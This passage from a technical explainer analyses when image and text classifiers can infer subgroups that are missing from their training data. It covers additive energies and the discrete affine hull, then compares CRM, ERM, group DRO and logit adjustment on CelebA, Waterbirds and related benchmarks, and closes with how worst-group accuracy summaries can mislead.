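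The reason is that any three corners of a rectangle give the fourth, by the same sum as in Waterbirds. An inferred cell can then serve as a corner of another rectangle, until the whole block is full. Here is an invented example with six training groups:

| | Indoors | Street | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Training | Training | – | – |
| Dog | Inferable | Training | – | – |
| Cow | – | – | Training | Inferable |
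| Horse | – | – | Training | Training |

Each of the two components determines one withheld group. The eight cells with a dash cannot be inferred, even though every animal and every setting occurs in training. Adding dogs on grass to the training set would link the two components and make all 16 combinations inferable.

In an earlier paper, *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) reached a similar conclusion about functions that add up a separate contribution from each feature. They proved that such functions can extrapolate to new distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is nearly redundant given the others. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the condition for discrete attributes is that a graph of the observed combinations is connected.

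In a table with two rows and two columns, there are only three kinds of deletion that leave at least two groups:

| Deleted | What remains | Is the missing part inferable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | Three linked cells | Yes |
| Two groups in opposite corners | Two unlinked cells | No |
| A whole row or column | One label or attribute value is missing | No |

Withholding two opposite corners of the two-by-two grid of groups makes the label and the attribute coincide in training. If waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are both withheld, every remaining waterbird is on water and every remaining landbird is on land, so the training data don't determine whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or to the water. The remaining groups are encoded as [1 0 1 0] and [0 1 0 1]. Every weighted sum of these has equal first and third entries, but the encoding of waterbirds on land has a one in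 the first and a zero in the third. Both birds and both backgrounds still occur in training, so this split can satisfy both conditions of compositional shift, which shows that those conditions alone don't make a test solvable.

Inference also fails when a whole row or column is deleted, for a simpler reason. Without any waterbirds, the waterbird position is zero in every training group, so no weighted sum of those groups can have a one there. The definition of compositional shift already excludes this case.

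Mahajan and colleagues' benchmarks all pass the grid check. Every scenario in Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, MultiNLI and CivilComments deletes one cell from a full table, which always leaves the rest linked. In the version of CelebA with five attributes, one can hold three attributes fixed and use a rectangle formed by varying the other two. NICO++ lacks 23 of its 360 combinations, but separating some settings from the others would take at least 60 missing combinations, so all 23 are in the hull as long as each class occurs in training in at least one setting.

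### Why nothing outside the hull is determined

Mahajan and colleagues' Theorem 10 shows that a model with additive energies can match every training group perfectly and still be wrong about groups outside the hull.

When only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water remain in training, infinitely many models fit these groups equally well but disagree about the missing ones. Starting from the true energies, we can add any function h(x) to the landbird term and subtract it from the land term. The two changes cancel for landbirds on land, and waterbirds on water use neither term. But the energy of landbirds on water rises by h(x), and that of waterbirds on land falls by h(x). More photographs of the two training groups would not help to choose between these models.

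A classifier may still succeed if it learns the shape of the birds before the backgrounds, or if pretraining has taught it to separate the two. Such success would depend on the network or its earlier data, because the benchmark's training groups fit the wrong answer just as well as the right one.

### How many groups are enough

Two attributes with d values each form a grid of d² groups. If the designer can choose the training groups, 2d − 1 of them can be enough to determine the rest, for example one full row and one full column. For d = 50, that is 99 of 2,500 groups.

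If the groups are a random selection, some draws are wasted on combinations that the earlier ones already determine. For m attributes with d values each, Theorem 3 puts a sufficient number of draws at

2c(md + d log d),

where log is the natural logarithm, d is large, and the probability that the hull covers all dᵐ combinations is greater than 1 − 1/c. With m = 2, d = 50 and c = 2, this is 4 × (100 + 195.6), or about 1,180 draws from 2,500 combinations, for a guarantee of just over 50%. The version that Mahajan and colleagues prove in their appendix, 2cd(m + 1 + log d), gives about 1,380.

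The proof counts how often a new draw falls outside the current hull. Each such draw adds one dimension, up to the full hull's m(d − 1). While the hull covers less than half the combinations, a random draw falls outside it more than half the time, so each new dimension takes fewer than two draws on average. The last few dimensions take longer, which is where the d log d comes from.

The bound is very cautious for two attributes. Raising the guarantee to 90% would take about 5,900 draws, more than the number of combinations. In practice, the main obstacle is that some value is never drawn. About 250 draws give an even chance of drawing all 100 values, and when all of them appear, the combinations are nearly always linked. The bound is more useful with many attributes, because it grows in proportion to m while the number of combinations grows exponentially. With ten attributes of ten values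 and c = 2, it is about 490 draws out of ten billion combinations. The bound is useless for Waterbirds, because it would require more than 20 draws from four groups, and the grid gives the exact answer.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested CRM in simulations with progressively fewer training groups. They gave each attribute value its own direction in a 100-dimensional space and drew each example from a normal distribution centered on the average of its values' positions. With two attributes of 10 to 50 values each, CRM trained on 20% of the groups predicted the first attribute with about 90% accuracy, within 10 points of its accuracy when trained on all groups. With seven to nine attributes of two values each, CRM stayed within 10 points of its all-group accuracy when trained on 10% of the groups.

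These results show that CRM can find much of the available information from finite data, but they don't show that every group was inferable. With d = 10, 20% of the groups is 20, only one more than the minimum of 19, and a random choice of 20 would almost always leave some combinations outside the hull. Average accuracy over all groups can be high even when some groups can't be inferred. The simulations also don't test additivity, because the data were additive by construction.

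### Where additivity may fail

Waterbirds probably comes closest to the assumption. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, so one energy term can score the bird's pixels and the other can score the rest. MetaShift's photographs don't have this separation. If outdoor dogs tend to run and outdoor cats tend to sit on walls, but both mostly lie down indoors, then the effect of being outdoors depends on the animal. A model that inferred outdoor cats from the other three groups would predict that they run.

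Mahajan and colleagues give CivilComments as a text example that additive energies can describe, with one term for whether the language is toxic and another for which identity it mentions. This works for insults that are equally insulting to everyone, but the toxicity of a word can depend on the identity. "Hysterical" may mean "very funny" in a comment about a man and be an insult in a comment about a woman.

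Suppose, to simplify, that the only recorded feature of a comment is whether it contains this word. Suppose also that the word appears in 1% of harmless comments about men, 1% of toxic comments about men, and 1% of harmless comments about women. Additivity then implies that it appears in 1% of toxic comments about women too. If the true figure is 5%, it cannot be inferred from the other three groups.

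Three groups of a two-by-two table are not enough to test additivity, because additive energies can fit any three distributions exactly. The assumption restricts only the fourth group. Larger tables allow one check for each training group beyond the number of rows plus columns minus one. With one group withheld, MultiNLI allows one check and CivilComments allows six, while NICO++ allows 272.

The designer can check whether additivity holds by using the deleted examples, which are unavailable to the methods under test. One possible check on CelebA is to train one classifier to tell men from women among blond people and another to do so among everyone else. If additivity holds and both classifiers estimate probabilities well, their log-odds should differ by the same amount on every photograph.

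Studies of image features give some indirect evidence. Suppose a network represents each image as a list of numbers, and each group's images scatter around u(y) + v(a), where u(y) depends on the label and v(a) on the attribute. If the scatter is normally distributed and the same in every group, the features have additive energies, because expanding the squared distance leaves no term that involves the image, the label and the attribute together.

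Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, looked for sums of this kind in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of pretrained image networks. They found this structure only in part, and its degree correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations. They also proved that, for attributes with two values and under further conditions, a model whose final step is linear must have this structure to handle every combination. These results concern a network's features rather than the images, but they suggest that additivity is a matter of degree.

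*Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Liu, Li and Niu, 2026) tests the arithmetic more directly. To recognize sliced bread without training photographs of it, the method takes image features for sliced tomatoes, subtracts those for fresh tomatoes and adds those for fresh bread, each measured relative to the features of its caption. If slicing affects bread and tomatoes differently, the result will include effects specific to tomatoes and omit those specific to bread.

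This was tested on MIT-States, a collection of photographs of objects in different states. For 400 unseen combinations, the cosine similarity between the estimated and actual average features was 0.54, compared with 0.29 for the caption alone. However, the estimate included a learned correction, and an estimate based only on other states of the same object reached 0.55. The cross-object sums added little to the rest of the method, since leaving them out lowered its overall score only from 24.3 to 24.2.

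In MIT-States, 95.8% of the unseen combinations could be reached with a single rectangle, as could 100% and 99.6% in two other datasets. If these datasets are typical, most missing combinations lie inside the hull, and the harder question is whether additivity holds well enough for that to help.

What a failed test shows therefore depends on the split. If the withheld group is outside the hull, failure is weak evidence about a method's ability to recombine what it has learned, because the training groups don't determine the answer. If the group is inside the hull and additivity holds, the answer could in principle be inferred from the training groups, so the failure is due to the method or to too little data. If additivity fails, the group may be unpredictable from the others even though it passes the grid check.

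If one method does well on a withheld group, that can show without any theory that good performance was possible. When blond men were withheld from training on CelebA, CRM's worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, against 27.7% for ordinary training. The remaining photographs and the pretrained network were evidently enough to do well, so ordinary training's low score reflects how it used them. In its worst MultiNLI scenario, CRM reached only 31.0%. It is unclear from that score alone whether CRM missed something in the remaining sentence pairs or whether they lacked the necessary information.

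## How training methods behave when a group is missing

Of the eight methods that Mahajan and colleagues tested on CelebA, only CRM kept nearly all of its worst-group accuracy when blond men were missing from the training data. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy, first with every group in training and then without blond men.

| Method | What it does | All groups | Without blond men |
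|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimizes the average loss | 52.0% | 27.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Seeks features for which one classifier is best in every environment | 67.7% | 28.7% |
| Risk extrapolation (VREx) | Evens out the loss across environments | 89.0% | 30.3% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two examples and their labels | 62.0% | 37.0% |
| Group DRO | Concentrates on the groups with the highest loss | 91.0% | 51.7% |
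| Supervised logit adjustment (sLA) | Corrects for how often each label occurs with each attribute | 86.7% | 54.7% |
| Logit correction (LC) | Makes nearly the same correction | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| CRM | Learns one score per attribute and recombines them | 89.0% | 88.0% |

With all groups present, VREx, group DRO and LC did at least as well as CRM. They have trouble when a group has no training examples, and for most of these methods the reason follows from the formula.

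### Ordinary training

ERM doesn't use group counts, so its formula is still defined when a group is empty. But if the missing group is blond men, the training data has no examples that contradict the rule that men are never blond.

The most extreme results are on MultiNLI, where three scenarios withhold the sentence pairs that have a particular label and no negation word. ERM's worst-group accuracy in these scenarios was 0.7%, 0.0% and 0.0%. The two zeros almost certainly belong to the withheld groups, because the group-balanced accuracies imply that the other five groups averaged 80% in one scenario and 82% in the other, about what ERM achieved with nothing deleted. With no examples from those groups in training, the classifier apparently never gave the correct label to their test examples.

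Withholding a group can also weaken the association between the label and the attribute. When Mahajan and colleagues withheld the non-blond men from CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 52.0% to 86.7%. Only 1,387 of the remaining 95,896 photographs show men, so telling men from women barely helps a classifier. All of these men are blond, so blond men are no longer exceptions among men.

### Reweighting, invariance and blending

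Group reweighting divides each example's loss by the frequency of its group, so it can't upweight a group that has no examples. The missing group's frequency is zero, but a program usually won't report a division by zero because it looks up weights only for examples that exist. Training runs normally and balances the remaining groups. In CelebA without blond men, the weights are about 7.1 for blond women, 2.3 for other women and 2.4 for men.

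After this weighting, half of the women are blond and none of the men are, so gender still predicts hair colour. For the two to be independent, each group's weighted share must equal the share of its hair colour times the share of its gender. The share of blond men is zero under any weights, so independence would require giving zero weight to either all blond people or all men, and the model could then learn nothing about the people left out.

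IRM and VREx compare a classifier's performance across environments. If the environments are men and women, and the training data has no blond men, the rule "blond hair on a woman" makes no mistakes in either environment, so a penalty for differences between environments doesn't penalize this rule. Both methods scored within three points of ERM, which is consistent with this.

Mixup creates new training examples by averaging existing ones with positive weights, but reaching the missing group requires a negative weight, as the sums for the discrete affine hull showed.

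### Group DRO

Group DRO looks for network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over q of Σ q(g) · L(g, θ),

where L(g, θ) is the average loss on group g, and the weights q(g) are non-negative and add up to one. In Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, each training step multiplies q(g) by exp(η · L(g, θ)), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights. Groups with a high loss therefore gain weight.

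A group without examples has no measurable loss. If a program keeps an entry for the group and records its loss as zero, the group's weight is multiplied by exp(0) = 1 at each step. The other groups' weights are multiplied by larger numbers, so the empty group's share of the total weight shrinks. Even a large weight would not affect training, because the group has no loss to multiply.

Group DRO can still even out the remaining groups, which may help or hurt the missing one. Without blond men, giving the three remaining groups equal weight raises the share of blond people from 14% to a third. This makes the classifier more likely to predict "blond", which is correct for the missing group, and group DRO beat ERM by 24 points. Without landbirds on water, equal weights raise the share of waterbirds from 24% to two thirds. This makes the classifier more likely to predict "waterbird", which is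 wrong for the missing group, and group DRO scored 11.7% against ERM's 28.0%. This reasoning explains only part of the results, since it correctly predicts which of the two methods does better in only five of the eight scenarios in Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Logit adjustment

A logit is the score that a classifier gives to a label before it converts its scores into probabilities. Supervised logit adjustment, as Tsirigotis and colleagues define it, adds a term to each logit during training:

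p(y|x, a) ∝ exp(h(x, y) + log p̂(y|a)).

Here h(x, y) is the network's logit for label y on input x, and p̂(y|a) is the share of training examples with attribute a that have label y. The added term accounts for how the attribute alone predicts the label, so the network only has to learn the rest. At test time, the experimenter uses h without the added term.

In the full CelebA training set, 2.0% of the men are blond, and log 0.02 is about −3.9. During training, the network has to score "blond" about 3.9 higher than "not blond" to classify a blond man as blond, which is how the few blond men have a strong effect.

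Without blond men, p̂(blond|man) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The formula then gives every man a probability of exactly one for "not blond", whatever the photograph looks like. Each man's loss is therefore zero regardless of the network's weights, so the 66,874 men contribute nothing to training and the classifier learns about hair colour only from women.

That loses information, but it is better than ERM, under which the classifier lowers its loss on the same 66,874 photographs by never calling a man blond. This may explain why, when blond men were missing from training, sLA scored twice as high as ERM but still 32 points lower than it did with all groups. The MultiNLI results also fit this explanation, since sLA's worst-group accuracy was 58.3% and 48.3% in the two scenarios where ERM's was 0.0%.

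A program may replace the zero with a small number to avoid an infinite value. Mahajan and colleagues' code listing for CRM replaces a zero frequency with 10⁻¹⁰, whose logarithm is about −23. Implementations of sLA and LC may or may not do the same, but the choice should matter little. With a logarithm of −23, the loss on a non-blond man is practically zero unless the network scores "blond" about 20 points higher than "not blond". Adding one imaginary blond man to the counts would give a logarithm of about −11, with much the same result.

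*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* introduced LC, which uses the joint frequency p(y, a) instead of p(y|a). The two corrections are identical when the attributes are known, because log p(y, a) = log p(y|a) + log p(a), and log p(a) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the logits become probabilities. Their worst-group accuracies were less than one point apart in all four CelebA scenarios. The gaps were larger on other datasets, including 15 points in one MetaShift scenario, perhaps because of the random draws of hyperparameters. When the attributes are unknown, LC uses a second network to infer them.

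Tsirigotis and colleagues tested several of these methods on their photographs of coloured objects, training on two to five of the six colours for each shape. They report group-balanced accuracy, so a classifier that got every shape-colour pairing from training right and every new one wrong would score the share of pairings included in training.

| Colours per shape | Pairings in training | ERM | Group DRO | LC | uLA |
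|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 94.6% | 98.1% |

ERM and group DRO stayed close to that share throughout, and LC rose well above it only with five colours. LC had to infer the colours here, while group DRO had the true ones. The last column shows unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), Tsirigotis and colleagues' own method, which replaces the attribute with the predictions of a network pretrained without labels. They credit its lead to the pretraining rather than to logit adjustment, based on a further experiment with three colours per shape. In that experiment, sLA with the true colours did much better than uLA, so good attribute labels matter a great deal when pairings are missing.

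Even with perfect labels, sLA leaves something out. If the energies are additive, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x, a) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, y) + log p(y|a) − log Z(y, a)).

The network's h(x, y) can replace −E₁(x, y), and the added term supplies log p(y|a). But sLA has no term for log Z(y, a), the group's normalizing constant, which depends on both the label and the attribute.

### Compositional risk minimization

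CRM does have such a term, and it can estimate the term for a group with no examples. With a label and one attribute, it works as follows:

1. **Count the groups.** Let p̂(y, a) be the share of the training data in each group.
2. **Compute the energies.** A network turns the input x into a list of features, and a linear layer turns the features into one energy E₁(x, y) for each label and one energy E₂(x, a) for each attribute value. For CelebA that makes four numbers per photograph.
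3. **Train a classifier for groups.** The score of a group is s(x, y, a) = −E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a) + log p̂(y, a) − B(y, a), where the bias B(y, a) is a single learnable number for each group. The group's probability is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all training groups. Training adjusts the network, the linear layer and the biases to make the correct group as probable as possible.
4. **Compute new biases.** For every group, including the missing one, the formula below gives a new bias B\*(y, a), using only the training examples.
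5. **Assume equal groups.** For a test input, the score of each group is now −E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a) + log q̂(y, a) − B\*(y, a), where q̂(y, a) is one divided by the number of possible groups. Dividing each exp(score) by their sum over all groups gives the probabilities q(y, a|x).
6. **Sum over the attribute.** The probability of a label is q(y|x) = Σ q(y, a|x), summed over all values of a. For "blond", this adds the probabilities of blond women and blond men.

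Step 3 trains the classifier by ordinary ERM to predict groups instead of labels. Because it has to predict gender as well as hair colour, the classifier learns what a man looks like from men and what blond hair looks like from blond women.

Step 4 is the unusual one. For n training examples x₁, …, xₙ, the new bias is

B\*(y, a) = log [(1/n) Σ exp(−E₁(xᵢ, y) − E₂(xᵢ, a)) / D(xᵢ)],

where D(xᵢ) is the sum of exp(s(xᵢ, y′, a′)) over all training groups (y′, a′), with the biases from step 3.

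This average is an estimate of log Z(y, a). Z(y, a) is the integral of exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) over all possible inputs, which no one can compute for photographs. But multiplying and dividing the integrand by p(x), the probability density of the training inputs, turns the integral into an average of exp(−E₁ − E₂)/p(x) over training inputs. The sum D(x) serves as p(x) because it adds up the densities of the training groups, each weighted by its frequency. The learned energies may all be off by some amount that depends on x but not on the group, but this error cancels between the numerator and D(x).

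Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM's probabilities are exactly right if the energies are additive, every test group lies in the discrete affine hull of the training groups, step 3 learns the training groups' probabilities perfectly, and the assumed test frequencies are correct.

For reimplementing CRM, the algorithm in the paper's appendix is a better guide than the PyTorch listing after it, which contains errors. The listing has the wrong sign in front of the energies in step 4, stores the new bias under a name that the prediction step doesn't use, and adds up logits instead of probabilities in step 6. Mahajan and colleagues call the listing pseudo-code, and their released program may not have these errors.

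### The example with four clusters

The example of points in a plane, used earlier to show how to infer a missing group, also shows where ERM goes wrong. Its four groups are centred on (±1, ±1). The group at (−1, −1) is missing from training, and the other three are equally common. The label z₁ determines the horizontal position, and the attribute z₂ determines the vertical position.

The best label classifier for these three groups answers z₁ = +1 whenever

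x₁ > −½ log(1 + exp(−2x₂)).

Where x₂ is large, this boundary is almost the vertical line x₁ = 0, which is the correct boundary. As x₂ decreases, it bends to the left and approaches the diagonal x₁ = x₂. At x₂ = −1, it lies at x₁ = −1.06, just to the left of the missing group's centre. The classifier mislabels points from the missing group that fall between the curve and the vertical line.

The table gives the probability of z₁ = +1 at the centre of each group.

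| Point | Best classifier for three groups | Best classifier for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 89% | 88% |
| (+1, −1) | 98% | 88% |
| (−1, +1) | 13% | 12% |
| (−1, −1), missing | 53% | 12% |

On points from the missing group, the first classifier is right about 46% of the time, and the second 84% of the time.

CRM starts from the same three groups but learns an energy for each coordinate. It learns the energy for z₁ = −1 from the group at (−1, +1) and that for z₂ = −1 from the group at (+1, −1). Their sum is the energy of the missing group, plus terms that don't affect the result. All four clusters have the same shape, so the four values of Z are equal and the new biases should be equal too. With four equally common groups, the most probable group at any point is the one whose quadrant contains the point. Summing over z₂ then gives the boundary x₁ = 0. Mahajan and colleagues' simulation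 came close to these regions, with small irregularities because the sample was finite.

In the example, the step 4 estimate of the missing group's bias weights a training point at (−1, −1) about 240 times as heavily as one at (+1, +1). The estimate therefore depends largely on the few training points that fall in the missing group's region. Photograph datasets may have hardly any such points, so the estimate could be unreliable on them even if the method is sound in principle.

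Logit adjustment would also solve this example. It lacks the term log Z, but that term is the same for all four groups, and the method could learn the boundary x₁ = 0 from the two groups with z₂ = +1. The example therefore distinguishes CRM from ERM, but not from sLA or LC.

### Replacing the new bias with the learned one

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether step 4 matters with real data by running CRM with the biases from step 3 and leaving everything else unchanged. The worst-group accuracies below are averages over each dataset's scenarios.

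| Dataset | Learned bias | New bias |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 55.7% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | 58.7% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 30.4% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 52.4% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ | 31.0% | 40.3% |

The gap is at least 14 points on every dataset except NICO++, where it is 9 points and the standard error of CRM's score is 4.3. The gap arises because the missing group's frequency in step 3 is practically zero, so training barely moves the group's learned bias from its starting value, which is zero in the printed listing. That starting value has no particular relation to the other biases, and an error of 3 in the missing group's bias multiplies the group's odds by about 20.

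With the learned bias, CRM did about as well as logit adjustment (sLA) on CelebA, scoring 58.9% against 57.4%, and much worse on Waterbirds, scoring 55.7% against 77.3%. CRM's results therefore depend heavily on the estimate of the missing constant, not just on predicting hair colour and gender jointly.

### Newer methods

Some methods from 2025 have been tested with missing groups, though under different conditions. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) left one group out of the training data for ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with two labels and two colours. One label made up half of the training data and appeared in only one colour. The other label appeared in both, with 10% of the training data in that same colour and 40% in the second.

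SCER computes the average features of each group and takes two kinds of difference between these averages. The difference between colours within a label gives a "spurious" direction, and the difference between labels within a colour gives a "core" direction. In addition to using a worst-group loss like group DRO's, training penalizes the classifier for relying on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core direction. With one of four groups missing, SCER can still compute one difference of each kind. These two differences are enough if colour changes the features in the same way for both labels, which is close to the additivity that CRM assumes.

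| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all groups | Worst-group accuracy, one group missing |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 9.7% |
| LISA (blends examples across groups) | 73.2% | 13.5% |
| Resampling | 72.2% | 16.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 44.1% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 59.6% |

Park and colleagues say LISA and resampling failed because they depend on available examples, which is consistent with the mechanisms above. SCER's lead over group DRO probably comes from the two directions, because in another of their experiments SCER without them scored exactly the same as group DRO. But the result covers only one missing group in one artificial dataset, and SCER still lost 14 points. The scores would also be somewhat inflated if the missing group stayed in the validation data.

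*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results on several datasets in which some test groups are missing from training. The method's worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds-95% and 83.0% on Waterbirds-100%. In Waterbirds-100%, judging by its name, every training bird is on its usual background, so two opposite groups are missing and both lie outside the discrete affine hull.

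A score of 83.0% must therefore depend partly on information from elsewhere. The title refers to the superclass, the broader category that the labels share, presumably "bird" here. Identifying which part of the picture is the bird would let a model rule out the water as what the label refers to. Vision-language models, which learn from images with captions, could supply this information. But captions such as "blond man" would also leak more about a missing group than ImageNet pretraining does.

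Published results for other recent methods are mainly on the standard benchmarks, where every group appears in training. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) modeled the inputs for each label, p(x|y), and used Bayes' rule to classify. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and predicted the label under which noise removal worked best. For text, they gave a language model a marker for each possible label in turn and predicted the label that made the text most probable. With all models trained from scratch, the generative classifiers' worst-group accuracy was 79.4% on Waterbirds against 32.2% for ERM, 69.4% against 50.5% on CelebA, and 61.4% against 53.3% on CivilComments.

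These are large gains, but they may not carry over to a missing group. In the example with four clusters, a perfectly fitted generative classifier would compute the same probabilities as the best ERM classifier and make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues argue that, in practice, generative models give more weight to features that consistently agree with the label. That might help with blond men too, and removing them from the training set and retraining would test this.

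*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends training examples a first classifier gets wrong to a separate "hard" branch of the network, which specializes in them. On CelebA, 73% of the blond men ended up in such branches. There is reason to expect difficulty if the training data contains no blond men, because no branch can then specialize in them.

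*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) trains a network by ERM, freezes it, and replaces its last layer with a varied set of classifiers trained on validation data. Its NICO++ experiment uses Yang and colleagues' division of the data, so the final classifiers could train on validation images of the 23 combinations that the first stage lacked. Even this experiment therefore does not test the method on groups missing from training.

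## From group accuracies to one reported number

Withholding each group in turn creates one scenario per group, and each scenario has one accuracy per test group. Each method therefore gets 16 accuracies on Waterbirds, 256 on CivilComments and 1,024 on the version of CelebA with 32 groups. Researchers have to reduce these to a few figures before they can rank the methods, and the ranking sometimes depends on how they reduce them.

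### Four summaries

Let acc(M, z, g) be the accuracy of method M on test group g after training without group z. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) each summarize a single scenario. Write W(M, z) for the WGA, the minimum of acc(M, z, g) over g. Two further summaries combine the K scenarios of a dataset:

- mean WGA: Σ W(M, z) / K, summed over the scenarios
- lowest WGA: L(M) = the minimum of W(M, z) over z

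A hypothetical method illustrates how the four relate. Its test set is 40% group A, 40% group B, 10% group C and 10% group D.

| Withheld | Accuracy on A | On B | On C | On D | Average | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 87% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 84.5% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| D | 95% | 90% | 85% | 60% | 88.5% | 60% |

The mean worst-group accuracy is 65% and the lowest is 50%. The scenario with the lowest worst-group accuracy also has the highest average accuracy, because group C is only a tenth of the test set.

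The order of the steps matters. Averaging each group's accuracy over the four scenarios before taking the minimum would give 80% instead of 65%, because each group does badly only in the scenario that withholds it. The order also matters when averaging over repeated runs. Mahajan and colleagues give a standard error for each WGA, so they must have taken the minimum within each run and then averaged.

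The lowest WGA is a minimum over both test groups and scenarios, so it is the smallest number in the whole table of accuracies. Adding numbers to a table can lower its minimum but never raise it. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes this point about the number of groups, and adds that a single difficult group is enough to pull WGA down, which is more likely when the groups are small. For example, with no group withheld, ERM's WGA fell from 52.0% on the version of CelebA with four groups to 0.0% on the version with 32, and CRM's fell from 89.0% to 73.7%. The lowest WGA on CivilComments, a minimum of 256 numbers, is therefore not comparable with the lowest on Waterbirds, a minimum of 16.

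*Stylized Meta-Album* suggests a steadier measure, "top-M worst-group accuracy", which presumably averages the M lowest group accuracies. On datasets with many groups, choosing models by top-3 worst-group accuracy almost always gave better results than the alternatives.

An accuracy labeled "worst" in a table can also be a mean. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) calculates its "worst" accuracy by taking the lowest of four group accuracies for each attribute and averaging these minima over the attributes. This average can hide a very low accuracy on one attribute.

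### Average accuracy and the size of the group

When blond men were missing from CelebA's training data, ERM had a higher average accuracy than CRM (96.0% vs. 91.3%) but a much lower WGA (27.7% vs. 88.0%).

The reason is the make-up of the test set. *ExMap* (2024) counts 9,767 non-blond women, 7,535 non-blond men, 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men, so blond men are 0.9% of the total. If they were ERM's worst group, ERM classified about 50 of them correctly. CRM classified at least 88% of every group correctly, which means at least 158 blond men. Those 108 extra correct answers add only half a point to CRM's average. Yet CRM's average was 4.7 points lower than ERM's, which means about 930 more errors overall, so CRM must have made more than 1,000 extra errors on the other three groups, or between eight and ten for each additional blond man it classified correctly.

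A test set with equal numbers from each group would reverse the classifiers' ranking by average accuracy. *HSFM* (2026), for example, uses a reduced version of CelebA with 100 test photographs from each group. Average accuracy on such a test set equals group-balanced accuracy, which was 78.0% for ERM and 91.0% for CRM.

A classifier can have a high average accuracy even if it has learned almost nothing about the label. Without blond women in training, ERM's average accuracy on CelebA was 87.0%, only slightly above the 86.7% from answering "not blond" for every photograph. The failure is visible in ERM's WGA, which was 4.0%.

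Average accuracy is less misleading on Waterbirds, where each of the two smallest test groups makes up 11.1% of the test set. A 60-point gain on one of them raises the average by 6.7 points.

WGA doesn't depend on these proportions. It is the lowest average accuracy that any mixture of the test groups could produce, because a weighted average can't fall below its smallest term and equals that term when all the weight is on it. Yang and colleagues use the same equivalence, stated for losses, to define the aim of their benchmark. WGA therefore suits someone who doesn't know which groups the classifier will be used on. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' proportions in use, is a better measure for someone who knows those proportions and cares equally about every error.

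### Giving CRM the true proportions

Mahajan and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by replacing CRM's assumption of equally common test groups with the test set's actual group proportions and leaving the new biases unchanged. The figures are means over each dataset's scenarios.

| Dataset | Average, equal groups | Average, true proportions | WGA, equal groups | WGA, true proportions |
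|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.1% | 91.6% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 94.3% | 81.8% | 34.1% |
| MetaShift | 87.6% | 89.2% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 74.7% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| CivilComments | 83.7% | 87.0% | 67.9% | 48.1% |
| NICO++ | 84.7% | 85.0% | 40.3% | 41.0% |

In CelebA's test set, non-blond men outnumber blond men 42 to 1. A classifier that uses these true proportions therefore treats the two groups as equally likely only when a man's photograph is 42 times as probable under "blond man" as under "non-blond man". For women the factor is about 4. A classifier that assumes equal proportions requires no such margin. Most men with doubtful hair colour are not blond, so using the true proportions raises average accuracy, but it also misses most of the blond men.

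How much worst-group accuracy falls depends on how uneven the test set is. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by only 3.5 to 1 on either background, and worst-group accuracy fell by 3.5 points. NICO++ has test groups of nearly equal size, so the true proportions are close to the assumed ones and the scores barely changed.

If CRM's probabilities are correct, using the true proportions maximises average accuracy, and using equal proportions maximises group-balanced accuracy. The choice can change how methods rank. With the true proportions, CRM's mean WGA on CelebA was 34.1%, below ERM's 39.0%, although its average accuracy was 8.5 points above ERM's. CRM's high WGA on this dataset therefore depends on the assumption of equal proportions, which favours small groups, as well as on good energies and biases.

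### The cost in precision

Most of the extra errors that CRM makes on CelebA are people wrongly classified as blond. WGA captures these errors poorly because, when label and attribute together define the groups, each group's accuracy is a recall, such as the share of blond men whom the classifier calls blond. WGA does not directly measure precision, which is the share of people called blond who really are.

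Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with the lowest precision of any class. In these examples, the training data included every group, and the attributes were known.

| Dataset | Method | WGA | Lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 70.6% | 49.6% |
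| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% |

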